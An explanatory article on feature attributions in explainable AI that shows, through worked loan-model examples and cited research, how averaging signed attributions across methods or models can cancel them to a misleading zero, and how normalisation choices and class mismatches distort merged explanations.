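# When averaging feature attributions cancels them: opposite signs, zero importance and rules that keep magnitude

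## Feature attributions and how several are merged into one

A feature attribution is a signed score for how much one input feature moved one of a machine-learning model's outputs. Such scores are used in explainable AI, the field that tries to make complex models' decisions understandable to the people who rely on them. For example, a loan officer may have to tell an applicant why a bank's neural network scored her application 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the officer can't read the reason from the network's thousands of weights. An explanation method takes the finished prediction and produces a score for every input feature. Together, these scores form an attribution vector.

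Suppose the bank's model starts from 0.72 and, for each of four features, adds a fixed weight times the feature's value. The table compares one applicant with the average applicant and then with a typical approved applicant. In both comparisons, a feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between the two applicants' values for that feature.

| Feature | Weight | Applicant | Average applicant | Attribution against the average | Typical approved applicant | Attribution against the approved |
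|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | +0.004 | 80 | 50 | +0.12 | 90 | −0.04 |
| Debt (% of income) | −0.010 | 45 | 30 | −0.15 | 25 | −0.20 |
| Missed payments | −0.080 | 0 | 1 | +0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Years at address | +0.010 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 | −0.02 |
| Model score | | 0.65 | 0.60 | sum: +0.05 | 0.91 | sum: −0.26 |

Relative to the average applicant, this applicant's income raised her score by 0.12, a positive attribution, and her debt lowered it by 0.15, a negative one. The sign of an attribution is the direction of the change and the magnitude is its size, so debt mattered more than income here even though its attribution is the lower number. Years at address has an attribution of zero, although the model gives it a weight of 0.010, because this applicant has lived at her address exactly as long as the average applicant. So even in a single vector, a zero need not mean that the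 model ignores the feature.

An attribution's sign also depends on which output is being explained, so that output must be stated. If the bank had explained the probability of refusal instead of approval, every sign in the table would be reversed. *XALIGN* (2026), a visual system for comparing explanations, did not have this difficulty with German credit data, because a problem with two classes has one positive direction. A weather problem with three classes needed a separate plot for each class.

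### Baseline and completeness

The baseline is the reference input against which a method measures a feature's effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) justifies using one by the way people assign blame. When people name a cause, they compare the outcome, at least implicitly, with what would have happened without it. For an image model, the baseline is often a black image. A loan model has several reasonable baselines, and two of them can give correct attributions with opposite signs. For example, an applicant's income of 80,000 counts in her favour when she is compared with the average applicant, but slightly against her when she is compared with the typical approved applicant.

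In each comparison the attributions add up to the difference between the two model scores. This property is completeness. For a model $F$, an input $x$, a baseline $x'$ and attributions $a_1, \dots, a_n$, it requires

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i = F(x) - F(x').$$

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) treats completeness as the property that gives an attribution's sign and magnitude their meaning. Completeness makes the +0.12 for income an amount of loan score, in the same units as the 0.65; otherwise the number would do little more than rank income among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the property most useful when people use the model's score as a number, such as when an insurer sets premiums from credit data.

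### The main explanation methods

The definition of a feature attribution does not determine a single way to compute one for a nonlinear model with interactions between features. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods, and six of them recur in the work on merging attributions.

The gradient, $\partial F/\partial x_i$, is the slope of the output with respect to one feature, evaluated at the given input. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied it to image classifiers by taking the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels.

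Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has travelled:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which runs the network on the input and on a reference input, then passes the difference in output, $\Delta t$, back through the layers in a single sweep. The contributions $C_i$ sum to this difference, $\sum_i C_i = \Delta t$, a property also called completeness.

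*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP distributes the output score backward through the layers, and the shares in every layer sum to that score. *What is relevant in a text document?* applies LRP to text classifiers and interprets the result as evidence for a class, evidence against it, or irrelevance.

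LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, treats the model $f$ as a black box. It samples altered copies of the input, weights them by their closeness $\pi_x$ to it, and fits a small linear model $g$ to the outputs of $f$ on these copies. The fit minimises $L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$, where $L$ is the misfit near the input and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions. In the paper's opening illustration, sneezing and headache count towards a prediction of flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

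SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, average the change in the expected output when feature $i$ joins a set $S$ of features whose values are already known:

$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

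where $N$ is the set of all $M$ features and $v(S)$ is the expected output given the features in $S$. The baseline is the output one would expect knowing nothing about the applicant.

On the linear loan model, with the average applicant as baseline, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and SHAP (if the features are independent) all give the attributions in the table's first column. The gradient gives the model's weights instead, so missed payments get −0.08 rather than +0.08. The weight is negative because one more missed payment would lower the score, but the applicant has none, which is better than average, so the attribution is positive. Two methods can therefore give the same feature opposite signs even on a linear model, because one measures the effect of changing the feature and the other measures the effect of its difference from the baseline.

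### Why one prediction has many attribution vectors

Curvature is another reason attribution methods disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function of one variable that rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays flat afterwards. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline. Integrated Gradients attributes this whole increase to $x$. They also consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. Integrated Gradients attributes the entire output to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$, while a Shapley calculation gives each of them one half. Both results satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of them seems somewhat subjective.

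*GRANITE* (2026), a framework for finding regions of the data where methods agree, addresses two sources of such conflicts: the treatment of interactions, as in the minimum, and correlation between features. If applicants with high incomes tend to carry more debt, a method must either let income stand in for debt when debt is unknown or treat the two as unrelated, and different versions of SHAP make different choices. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) give a longer list of what a method has to specify: the meaning of a feature's absence, the reference, the path from reference to input, the neighbourhood from which it samples, and the quantity it preserves when passing scores back through a network. In their view, one usually can't say which method is correct without first choosing among these assumptions.

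Even one method with one set of assumptions can produce several vectors. LIME draws random samples around the input, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines the uncertainty this causes. In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) point out that two runs on the same input can yield coefficients that differ in size or even in sign. DeepLIFT users may have several plausible references. In the method's original use on DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues merged attributions by shuffling each sequence repeatedly, computing scores against every shuffled copy and averaging the results.

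The model can vary too. A bank can usually train many models that fit its data about equally well, together called the Rashomon set. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) looks only at models that make the same predictions and finds that their feature attributions can still differ. An applicant may therefore get the same decision under either of two models but receive different reasons for it.

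### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, named the problem that arises when explanations of the same model prediction conflict and the user has to decide which to rely on. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms, 22 of whom almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction. Twenty-one had often encountered some form of disagreement, and nineteen counted a difference in sign among the top features as a disagreement. One of those nineteen had seen bankruptcy contribute positively to a loan denial in one explanation and negatively in another, and would have trusted the prediction only if given the first explanation.

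Of the 25 practitioners, 24 considered the scores of different methods not directly comparable, since LIME returns the coefficients of a fitted line and SHAP returns shares of a predicted probability. They compared top features, order and direction instead. Their caution matters for averaging because an arithmetic mean combines the raw scores. In 86% of responses to a separate online study, practitioners either resolved disagreements between methods with arbitrary heuristics, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them.

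Some researchers are less troubled by disagreement between methods, because conflicts carry information if the methods measure different things. *Position* (2026), a paper on the stability of explanations, partly accepts this view and concludes that one method is then not enough to call a model's explanations stable. *XALIGN* likewise treats agreement across methods as a practical sign of robustness, and disagreement as a possible sign of interactions, sparse data or an unstable region of the model. On this view, an analyst should keep the attribution vectors side by side, because merging them discards the conflict and whatever it could have revealed.

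### Why people merge explanations, and how

Merging explanations is convenient for an applicant, who wants one set of reasons, and for practitioners, who have difficulty choosing a method. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) starts from this second problem. It also gives a statistical reason to merge, since many gradient-based methods respond to noise and averaging is a common way to reduce it. A merged explanation may also be more robust, meaning that it changes less when the input changes slightly.

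Another reason to merge attributions is that individual explanations can be manipulated. A model's owner can build a classifier that discriminates while its LIME or SHAP explanations look harmless, and an attacker can alter an input so that the prediction stays the same but the explanation changes. To fool a merged explanation, an attacker has to shift the average of several methods, which is harder if their weaknesses differ. Vascotto and colleagues cite earlier experiments on images in which an aggregate was more robust to attacks that fooled one of its component methods or the model itself. This evidence supports using several methods, but it does not by itself favour the arithmetic mean over other ways of combining them.

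The mean is nevertheless the obvious merging rule, that is, the obvious formula for turning several vectors into one. With $L$ attribution vectors and $a_{l,j}$ as the score of feature $j$ in vector $l$, the signed mean is

$$\bar a_j = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} a_{l,j}.$$

The sum keeps each attribution's plus or minus sign. Bhatt and colleagues use this formula to combine methods. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) applies it to explanations of three models (a nearest-neighbour classifier, a random forest and a neural network).

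It remains in current use for decisions like the loan officer's. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *MESD*, want to measure whether a model's explanations are equally stable for different groups of people, such as Black women and white men. They begin with two loan applicants who have nearly identical finances and both receive approval. For one of them the model relies on income and credit history; for the other it relies on postal code and debt ratio. To obtain an explanation for each person, Popoola and Sheppard combine explainers such as SHAP and LIME in a weighted signed mean,

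$$\phi_{\text{ens}}(x) = \sum_{e} w_e\,\phi^{(e)}(x), \qquad w_e \ge 0,\quad \sum_e w_e = 1,$$

where $\phi^{(e)}(x)$ is the vector from explainer $e$. Before averaging they put the vectors on a common scale by a normalisation that keeps the signs and makes the magnitudes in each vector sum to 1. This deals with the complaint that LIME and SHAP scores are not comparable, at a price. The loan applicant's attributions of +0.12, −0.15, +0.08 and 0 have magnitudes that sum to 0.35, and after division by 0.35 they become about +0.34, −0.43, +0.23 and 0. They now add up to 0.14, no longer to the 0.05 by which her score exceeds the average, so completeness is gone before the averaging starts.

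Popoola and Sheppard next perturb each person's data slightly, recompute the merged vector and measure how far it has moved. Small movements yield a stability score near 1. Their metric, MESD, compares these scores across groups and gives extra weight to the worst-off. On the Adult Income data, a standard benchmark for predicting earnings, SHAP alone produced the largest disparities, and an even mixture of SHAP and LIME produced disparities below the midpoint of the two methods' separate results. They take this as evidence that merging stabilises explanations. That inference needs some care because the stability score depends only on distances between merged vectors. If the SHAP and LIME scores for postal code offset each other for an applicant and for every perturbed copy of her data, the merged score stays at zero and postal code counts as perfectly stable, however strongly each method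 weights it. This matters in practice because Popoola and Sheppard also use MESD as one of three objectives when they search for a model to deploy.

*Beyond single-model XAI* lists penalising strong conflicts of sign as one advantage of averaging, so a small merged score can be a deliberate effect of the rule. But a loan officer who sees only the merged vector can't tell whether a 0 means that the feature had no effect in any explanation or that its large positive and negative scores offset each other.

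## Constructed examples: how opposite signs average to zero

Two explanations are enough to produce the loan officer's ambiguous 0. If one method scores postal code at +0.3 and another scores it at −0.3, the signed mean is 0, as it is for any pair of scores $(v, -v)$. The two scores have the same magnitude and differ only in sign, but averaging them removes the magnitude too.

Scores can average to zero without forming equal and opposite pairs. In an example from Vascotto and colleagues, three methods score one feature $(v, v, -2v)$, with $v > 0$. The mean is zero, although every score has a magnitude of at least $v$. The researchers count this as a disadvantage of the mean and propose a rule based on rankings instead. *Beyond single-model XAI*, by the same four researchers, still uses the mean and lists this example among its open problems.

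In this example, a majority of the methods agree on the sign, but the scores still cancel because the mean depends on their sizes, not on how many share a sign. If the first two scores stay at $v$ and the third falls from 0 to $-v$ to $-2v$, the merged score falls from $0.67v$ to $0.33v$ to 0. *Beyond single-model XAI* counts the start of this decline as a benefit, because a method that is uncertain about a feature, with a score near zero, moderates the result. But a merged score of $0.33v$ could also come from three methods that all give the feature a low score.

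### The general condition and the net-to-gross ratio

For feature $j$, let $P_j$ be the sum of its positive scores and $N_j$ the sum of the magnitudes of its negative ones. With $L$ explanations, the signed mean and the mean magnitude are

$$\bar a_j = \frac{P_j - N_j}{L}, \qquad m_j = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}|a_{l,j}| = \frac{P_j + N_j}{L}.$$

The signed mean is zero exactly when $P_j = N_j$. Either all the scores are zero, or the positive and negative ones have the same total size. The net-to-gross ratio measures how much of the magnitude survives:

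$$r_j = \frac{|\bar a_j|}{m_j} = \frac{|P_j - N_j|}{P_j + N_j}.$$

The ratio equals 1 when all the nonzero scores have the same sign and 0 when they cancel completely. If a quarter of the total magnitude has the minority sign, the ratio is 0.5, so the merged score is half what it would be if all the signs agreed. If every explanation scores a feature at zero, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. The loan officer can therefore use the ratio to distinguish this kind of zero from one produced by cancellation.

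Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, look for the internal components of a language model that matter for its behaviour. They replace a component's activation on one prompt with its activation on another, record the change in the output, and repeat this over many pairs of prompts. A component can have a positive effect on some pairs and a negative effect on others. They measure this with a "cancellation ratio", which is one minus the net-to-gross ratio, computed over prompt pairs instead of explanation methods. They report that effects often cancel across prompts, so they average magnitudes when estimating a component's importance. They did not measure how many components a signed average would have missed.

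### Four features and three methods

The following scores are invented. Features B and C each keep the same sign in every explanation, D has no effect in any explanation, and A repeats the pattern $(v, v, -2v)$.

| Feature | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 | Signed mean | Mean magnitude | Net-to-gross ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
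| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The signed mean gives A the same 0 as D. It also ranks B above A, an error that is harder to notice than a suspicious zero. All three methods give A a larger magnitude than B, four times as large in methods 1 and 2 and eight times as large in method 3. An analyst who keeps the top two features by signed mean would report C and B and drop A, which has the largest mean magnitude of the four. Averaging the magnitudes would put A first but hide the methods' disagreement about its direction.

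### What normalisation changes

The exact zero for A depends on the units of the three methods. If method 3 used units ten times as large, its scores would be −8, 1, 3 and 0, and A's mean would be −2.4 instead of 0. Method 3 would then largely determine the merged vector. *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (2022) describes this problem for image explanations, where, without normalisation, PolyCAM's large scores dominate the average and SmoothGrad's scores, often small values around zero, have little effect. Researchers who average attributions therefore usually normalise them first, and their choice of formula affects cancellation.

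A common way to normalize the scores is to divide each method's vector by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared scores. Method 3's vector has length $\sqrt{0.64 + 0.01 + 0.09} \approx 0.86$, so its score for A becomes −0.93. The other two scores for A become 0.62 and 0.70, and the mean of the three is about 0.13. B's mean is 0.15 and C's is 0.61. A's mean is no longer exactly zero, but A still ranks below B even though the mean magnitude of A's scores is now 0.75. A's net-to-gross ratio is only 0.17.

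Vascotto and colleagues scale scores this way before averaging them, so the scores in their $(v, v, -2v)$ example are already scaled. Although dividing by length removes a zero average in one table, it can create one in another.

The next table shows the signed means that five kinds of normalisation produce from the same scores.

| Normalisation of each method's vector | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
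| None | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Length equal to 1 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Magnitudes sum to 1 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Min-max, from 0 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Z-score | 0.01 | −0.32 | 1.05 | −0.74 |
| Signed scores sum to 1 | 0.95 | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0 |

Popoola and Sheppard scale each vector so that the magnitudes of its entries sum to 1. Like scaling to unit length, this divides the vector by a positive number, so both formulas leave zeros at zero. Both also put A below B.

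Min-max normalisation subtracts a vector's lowest score from all of its scores and divides by the range. *WISCA* (2025), a consensus function for tabular data, uses it to bring all attributions into the range from 0 to 1. Applied to the signed scores, it ranks A above B, but this order depends on the signs of A's scores. If they were reversed to $(-0.4, -0.4, 0.8)$, A's merged score would be 0.33 and B's would be 0.44. The normalisation also turns method 3's −0.8, the largest score in the table by magnitude, into 0 because it is the lowest in its vector, and gives D a merged score of 0.24 although no method attributed any effect to it.

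The z-score subtracts the vector's average and divides by its standard deviation. *NormEnsembleXAI* (2024), a comparison of ways to combine explanations, cautions that normalisations that centre the data may change an attribution's sign and meaning. In the example, methods 1 and 2 have average scores of 0.25 and 0.225, above their score of 0.1 for B, so B becomes negative for them and stays positive for method 3. Centring has created a conflict of signs on a feature the three methods agreed about. D has the second-largest merged magnitude of the four features.

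### Dividing by a signed sum

The last row of the table is based on *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (Rieger and Hansen, 2019), which averages heatmaps (attributions for the pixels of an image) after scaling each one so that its relevance scores sum to 1. If all the scores are positive, this is the same as making their magnitudes sum to 1. If the signs are mixed, positive and negative scores cancel in the sum used as the divisor, so the divisor can be small or negative.

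Method 3's scores sum to −0.4. Dividing by −0.4 turns its −0.8 for A into +2.0 and its positive scores for B and C into −0.25 and −0.75. The merged vector then shows A as by far the most important feature and C, which all three methods scored highly, as nearly irrelevant. When the sum is close to zero, the distortion is much worse, and a small change in one score can reverse the signs. If method 3 had scored C at 0.69, its sum would have been −0.01 and its normalised score for A +80. At 0.71, the sum would have been +0.01 and the score for A −80.

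If a method satisfies completeness, its attributions sum to nearly zero whenever the model's output is close to its output at the baseline. The loan applicant's attributions against the average applicant sum to 0.05, and dividing by this sum gives income +2.4 and debt −3.0. Against the typical approved applicant, they sum to −0.26. Dividing by this negative sum gives debt +0.77, even though debt lowered her score by 0.20.

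Rieger and Hansen avoided this problem in their experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by keeping only positive evidence. They compared the methods that produce negative scores with filtered versions of the same methods and found negligible differences on their measures, which is reassuring for their image tests. In the invented table, however, the same filter would delete method 3's score for A, which is its largest in magnitude.

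### Partial cancellation is the ordinary case

Exact zeros need a coincidence of sizes, and real attributions will seldom sum to exactly 0. A merged score can still lose most of its magnitude without one. Suppose $L$ explanations all give a feature a score of size $v$, with signs $s_l$ that are independently positive or negative with equal probability. The signed mean is $\frac{v}{L}\sum_l s_l$. Its expected value is 0, and because the variance of each sign is 1, its variance is

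$$\frac{v^2}{L^2}\cdot L = \frac{v^2}{L}.$$

The root-mean-square, or typical size, of the signed mean is therefore $v/\sqrt{L}$. This is $0.58v$ for three explanations, about $0.32v$ for ten and $0.1v$ for a hundred, while the mean magnitude is always $v$. With ten explanations, the signs split five to five about 25% of the time and six to four or closer about 66% of the time, which leaves a merged score with a magnitude of at most $0.2v$. All ten signs agree in only 0.2% of cases.

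Adding more explanations therefore makes the loss larger. Whether this is a defect depends on what the signs represent, which you can't tell from the merged number. If the feature has no real effect and the scores are sampling noise, this $1/\sqrt{L}$ shrinkage is why people usually average measurements. If the feature has a strong effect whose direction depends on the baseline or the model, the same shrinkage hides that effect.

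Independent random signs are an extreme assumption, since explanations of the same prediction share a model and an input. Milder disagreement still shrinks the merged score. If a feature's score is $v$ in eight of ten explanations and $-v$ in the other two, its merged score is $0.6v$, and it ranks below a feature whose score is only $0.65v$ in all ten.

This arithmetic doesn't show how often cancellation occurs in practice. *Null importance* (2026), a paper on what it means for a feature to be irrelevant, raises the possibility of cancellation in a causal version of Shapley values. It presents this as a problem of identification, meaning that a zero does not establish that the feature has no effect. It explicitly does not claim that cancellation is common in applications, and it says that no known earlier work on these causal values shows that cancellation is frequent or gives a general condition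 that rules it out.

### False conflict from different output classes

Two explanations can have opposite signs without disagreeing. Explaining refusal instead of approval reverses the sign of every attribution, so averaging one explanation of each, from the same method and model, gives zero for every feature.

This can happen by default when the explanations come from several models. Vascotto and colleagues explain the output neuron with the largest score, which belongs to the class that the model predicts. This is harmless with a single network, because DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and LRP then all explain the same output, but several models may predict different classes. In two-class problems, *Beyond single-model XAI* reverses the signs of the scores from the model that disagrees with the others. If model 1 predicts the other class, the vectors to be averaged are $(-\mathbf a_1, \mathbf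 a_2, \mathbf a_3)$. The paper's three models disagreed on the class for 198 of the 1,000 test points in the Adult Income data and for 142 of 500 in HELOC, a credit dataset.

Suppose one loan model predicts refusal and gives debt a score of +0.20 towards refusal. Two other models predict approval and give debt scores of −0.15 and −0.25 towards approval. In all three models, debt counts against the applicant, but the mean of the raw scores is −0.07. Reversing the sign of the first score, so that all three measure support for approval, changes the mean to −0.20 and raises the net-to-gross ratio from 0.33 to 1.

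For some explanation methods, reversing the signs gives exactly the explanation of the other class. This is true of Integrated Gradients on probabilities, because the gradient of $1-p$ is minus the gradient of $p$. It is also true of the nearest-neighbour explanation in *Beyond single-model XAI*. For each feature, that method takes the input's average distance to nearby training points of the other class and subtracts its average distance to those of the predicted class, so exchanging the classes reverses the sign. With LRP the reversal is only approximate, because LRP scores sum to the output itself, say 0.65 for approval and 0.35 for refusal, and two vectors with positive sums can't be negatives of each other.

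Logits cause a further problem. These are the raw class scores $z_1, \dots, z_n$ that a network computes before the softmax function turns them into probabilities,

$$y_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}.$$

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, point out that adding the same amount $t$ to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because $e^t$ cancels in the softmax. But if $t$ depends on the input, it changes the gradient of every logit. For example, a model with one feature $x$ might have logits $0.3x + t$ for approval and $-0.3x + t$ for refusal. With $t = 0$, the gradients are 0.3 and −0.3. With $t = 0.5x$, they are 0.8 and 0.2, although the probabilities are the same. Reversing the sign of the refusal gradient now gives −0.2, which appears to conflict with 0.8. Explaining the probabilities, or the difference between the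 two logits, avoids this apparent conflict.

Lerma and Lucas demonstrated the effect on VGG19, a standard image classifier. They added to every logit a large multiple of the activity in the upper left corner of the last pooling layer. Heatmaps computed from the logits with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, moved to that corner whether the class was a soccer ball or a maze. The predictions and the heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change. Because Lerma and Lucas modified the network deliberately, the example shows that this can happen to logit explanations, but not how often it does.

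*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues that explaining probabilities is more consistent than explaining logits, because the usual training loss applies the softmax to the logits before comparing the result with the targets. According to *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), current attribution methods generally don't clearly distinguish between the two.

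With three or more classes, reversing signs does not work, because evidence against one class is not evidence for any particular other class. An analyst has to choose one class and compute every model's explanation for that class, even if the model predicts a different one.

A mismatch between two classes is also recognisable, because it reverses every sign in a vector. In the table of four features, reversing method 3 would give A three positive scores, but it would also give B and C one negative score each, where all three methods had agreed. The conflict over A therefore probably has another source. An analyst should reverse signs only when the records show that an explanation refers to the other class, since reversing vectors until they agree would manufacture the consensus that the average is supposed to test.

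When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend checking first that both explain the same output, and that they divide the input into the same features. The next steps are to compare their baselines and how they treat absent features, then to measure each method's approximation error. The baseline can affect signs in particular, and they cite a result in which the signs of most features differed between Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and with a mean baseline. They regard a disagreement as substantive only if all of these match. They also ask researchers to state whether published attributions are signed, absolute or normalised, because readers otherwise can't compute a net-to-gross ratio or tell which values were combined to produce a 0.

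## Theorems: what an average of explanations describes, and when zero is correct

A merged score of zero can be exactly right. Suppose a bank trains several networks and scores each applicant by the mean of their outputs. For some explanation methods, the signed mean of the networks' attributions equals the attribution of this averaged model. If a feature's mean attribution is zero, its attribution in the model the bank uses is also zero.

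### Linearity in the model

This result holds for methods that are linear in the model. Write $A(F)$ for the attribution vector that a method computes for model $F$ at a fixed input and baseline. Linearity requires

$$A(aF_1 + bF_2) = a\,A(F_1) + b\,A(F_2)$$

for any two models and any numbers $a$ and $b$. Sundararajan and colleagues include it among their axioms because they want attributions to preserve any linear structure within a network. For $B$ models with weight $1/B$ each, the left side is the attribution of the averaged model $\bar F$ and the right side is the signed mean.

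Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, write out the proof for Integrated Gradients:

$$a_j(\bar F) = \delta_j\int_0^1 \partial_j \bar F\,d\alpha = \delta_j\int_0^1 \frac1B\sum_b \partial_j F_b\,d\alpha = \frac1B\sum_b \delta_j\int_0^1 \partial_j F_b\,d\alpha = \frac1B\sum_b a_j(F_b),$$

where $\delta_j = x_j - x'_j$ and $\partial_j$ is the derivative with respect to feature $j$ at the point $x' + \alpha(x-x')$. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, and the same is true of integrals, so the sum over models can move outside both.

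The SHAP values of an averaged model are the mean of its members' SHAP values. SHAP starts from $v(S)$, the expected output given the features in $S$, and the averaged model's $v(S)$ is the mean of the members' $v(S)$. The Shapley formula then takes a weighted sum of differences between these values, with the same weights for every model, which preserves the mean. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, credit Shaikhina and colleagues with showing that this holds for linear methods in general.

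The proof for Integrated Gradients assumes that all the models share a baseline and a path. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) mentions variants that bend the path around regions where the model's gradient is steep, or make it follow the gradient. Each model may then have its own path, and the proof no longer applies.

The explained output must also be the one that the bank averages. Suppose one network gives an applicant a 0.9 probability of approval and another gives 0.5. The mean probability is 0.70. If an analyst explains the log-odds instead, the mean of the attributions describes a model that averages log-odds. That model gives the applicant log-odds of $\tfrac12(\ln 9 + \ln 1) = \ln 3$, a probability of 0.75. A bank that decides by majority vote doesn't average the networks' outputs, so the result doesn't describe its decisions. The result also doesn't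 extend to importance measures based on a model's prediction error, many of which are not linear in the model.

### Two models and two equal inputs

Suppose the bank's records hold each applicant's income twice, in inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the two values are always equal. One network has learned $x_1 + x_2$ and another has learned $-x_1 + 3x_2$. Both output twice the income for every applicant. Their average is

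$$\tfrac12\bigl[(x_1 + x_2) + (-x_1 + 3x_2)\bigr] = 2x_2.$$

For an applicant with an income of 1 in scaled units and a baseline of 0, the attributions are as follows.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1: $x_1 + x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Model 2: $-x_1 + 3x_2$ | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Averaged model: $2x_2$ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean magnitude over models 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that four methods give each feature of a linear model the same attribution, its coefficient times its value. The methods are gradient times input, LRP, DeepLIFT and occlusion, which removes one feature at a time. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) derives the same product within a more general theory of linear attribution methods.

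The zero for $x_1$ is correct for the averaged model, because the formula $2x_2$ does not contain $x_1$ and an axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues requires a zero for any input that doesn't affect the function's output. But it is wrong for each model on its own. If $x_1$ rises from 1 to 2 while $x_2$ stays at 1, model 1's output rises from 2 to 3 and model 2's falls from 2 to 1. A bank that trained both models can therefore report the zero only if it uses their average rather than just one of them.

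$x_1$ carries all the information about the target that $x_2$ does, even though the averaged model does not use it and its attribution is zero. If the bank lost the column $x_2$, it could use $x_1$ instead and make exactly the same predictions.

Which input gets a mean attribution of zero depends on which models the bank happened to train. Every model of the form $c\,x_1 + (2-c)\,x_2$ makes the same predictions on the bank's data, so they all belong to the same Rashomon set. Adding a third network with $c = 3$, which computes $3x_1 - x_2$, changes the mean attributions from (0, 2) to (1, 1). Averaging this network with model 1 alone gives (2, 0), which makes $x_2$ look irrelevant instead of $x_1$.

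### What the zero means when inputs depend on each other

The two models differ only on inputs that no applicant has, those with $x_1 \neq x_2$. Integrated Gradients still gives them different attributions because it takes the slope for one feature while holding the other fixed. Interventional SHAP does too, because it replaces absent features with their baseline values and so evaluates the models at (1, 0) and (0, 1).

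Conditional SHAP uses the expected output given the features that are known. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent, and here they are as dependent as they can be. Anyone who knows that $x_1 = 1$ also knows that $x_2 = 1$, so $v(\{1\})$, $v(\{2\})$ and $v(\{1,2\})$ are all 2. If the average income is 0 in scaled units, $v(\varnothing) = 0$, and each input gets

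$$\tfrac12(2 - 0) + \tfrac12(2 - 2) = 1.$$

This is the result for both models and for their average, so there is nothing to cancel.

Michiels and colleagues propose a third treatment, in which the analyst supplies a causal graph of the inputs and the method counts a feature's influence through the features it causes as part of its effect. If the bank's software fills in $x_2$ by copying $x_1$, the whole effect of $x_2$ passes to $x_1$, and all three models get the attributions (2, 0). In the averaged model $2x_2$, $x_1$ therefore gets an attribution of 2 although it does not appear in the formula. Michiels and colleagues accept this departure from the usual axiom because a feature absent from the model can still cause one that is present.

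| Method | Model 1 | Model 2 | Averaged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients or interventional SHAP | (1, 1) | (−1, 3) | (0, 2) |
| Conditional SHAP | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Causal Integrated Gradients, $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

In every row, the last column is the mean of the other two, so linearity holds. The causal method is linear only under conditions on the graph and on the fitted relations between inputs, which the three models here share. Michiels and colleagues say that using dependencies is contested, but consider it preferable when the aim is to understand the process that generated the data. A bank that wants to know how a typing error in $x_1$ would change its model's output needs the numbers in the top row.

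### When models disagree about an irrelevant feature

Opposite signs can also come from chance differences in training, and averaging then reduces the error. Laberge and colleagues trained five neural networks on simulated data with four inputs, one of which, $x_4$, had no influence on the target and was independent of the other three. At the input they examined, the networks' SHAP attributions for $x_4$ had a mean of −0.15 and a variance of 0.12, so their root-mean-square size was $\sqrt{0.15^2 + 0.12} \approx 0.38$. The true function's attribution for $x_4$ is 0, so the signed mean is closer to the correct value than a typical network's score is.

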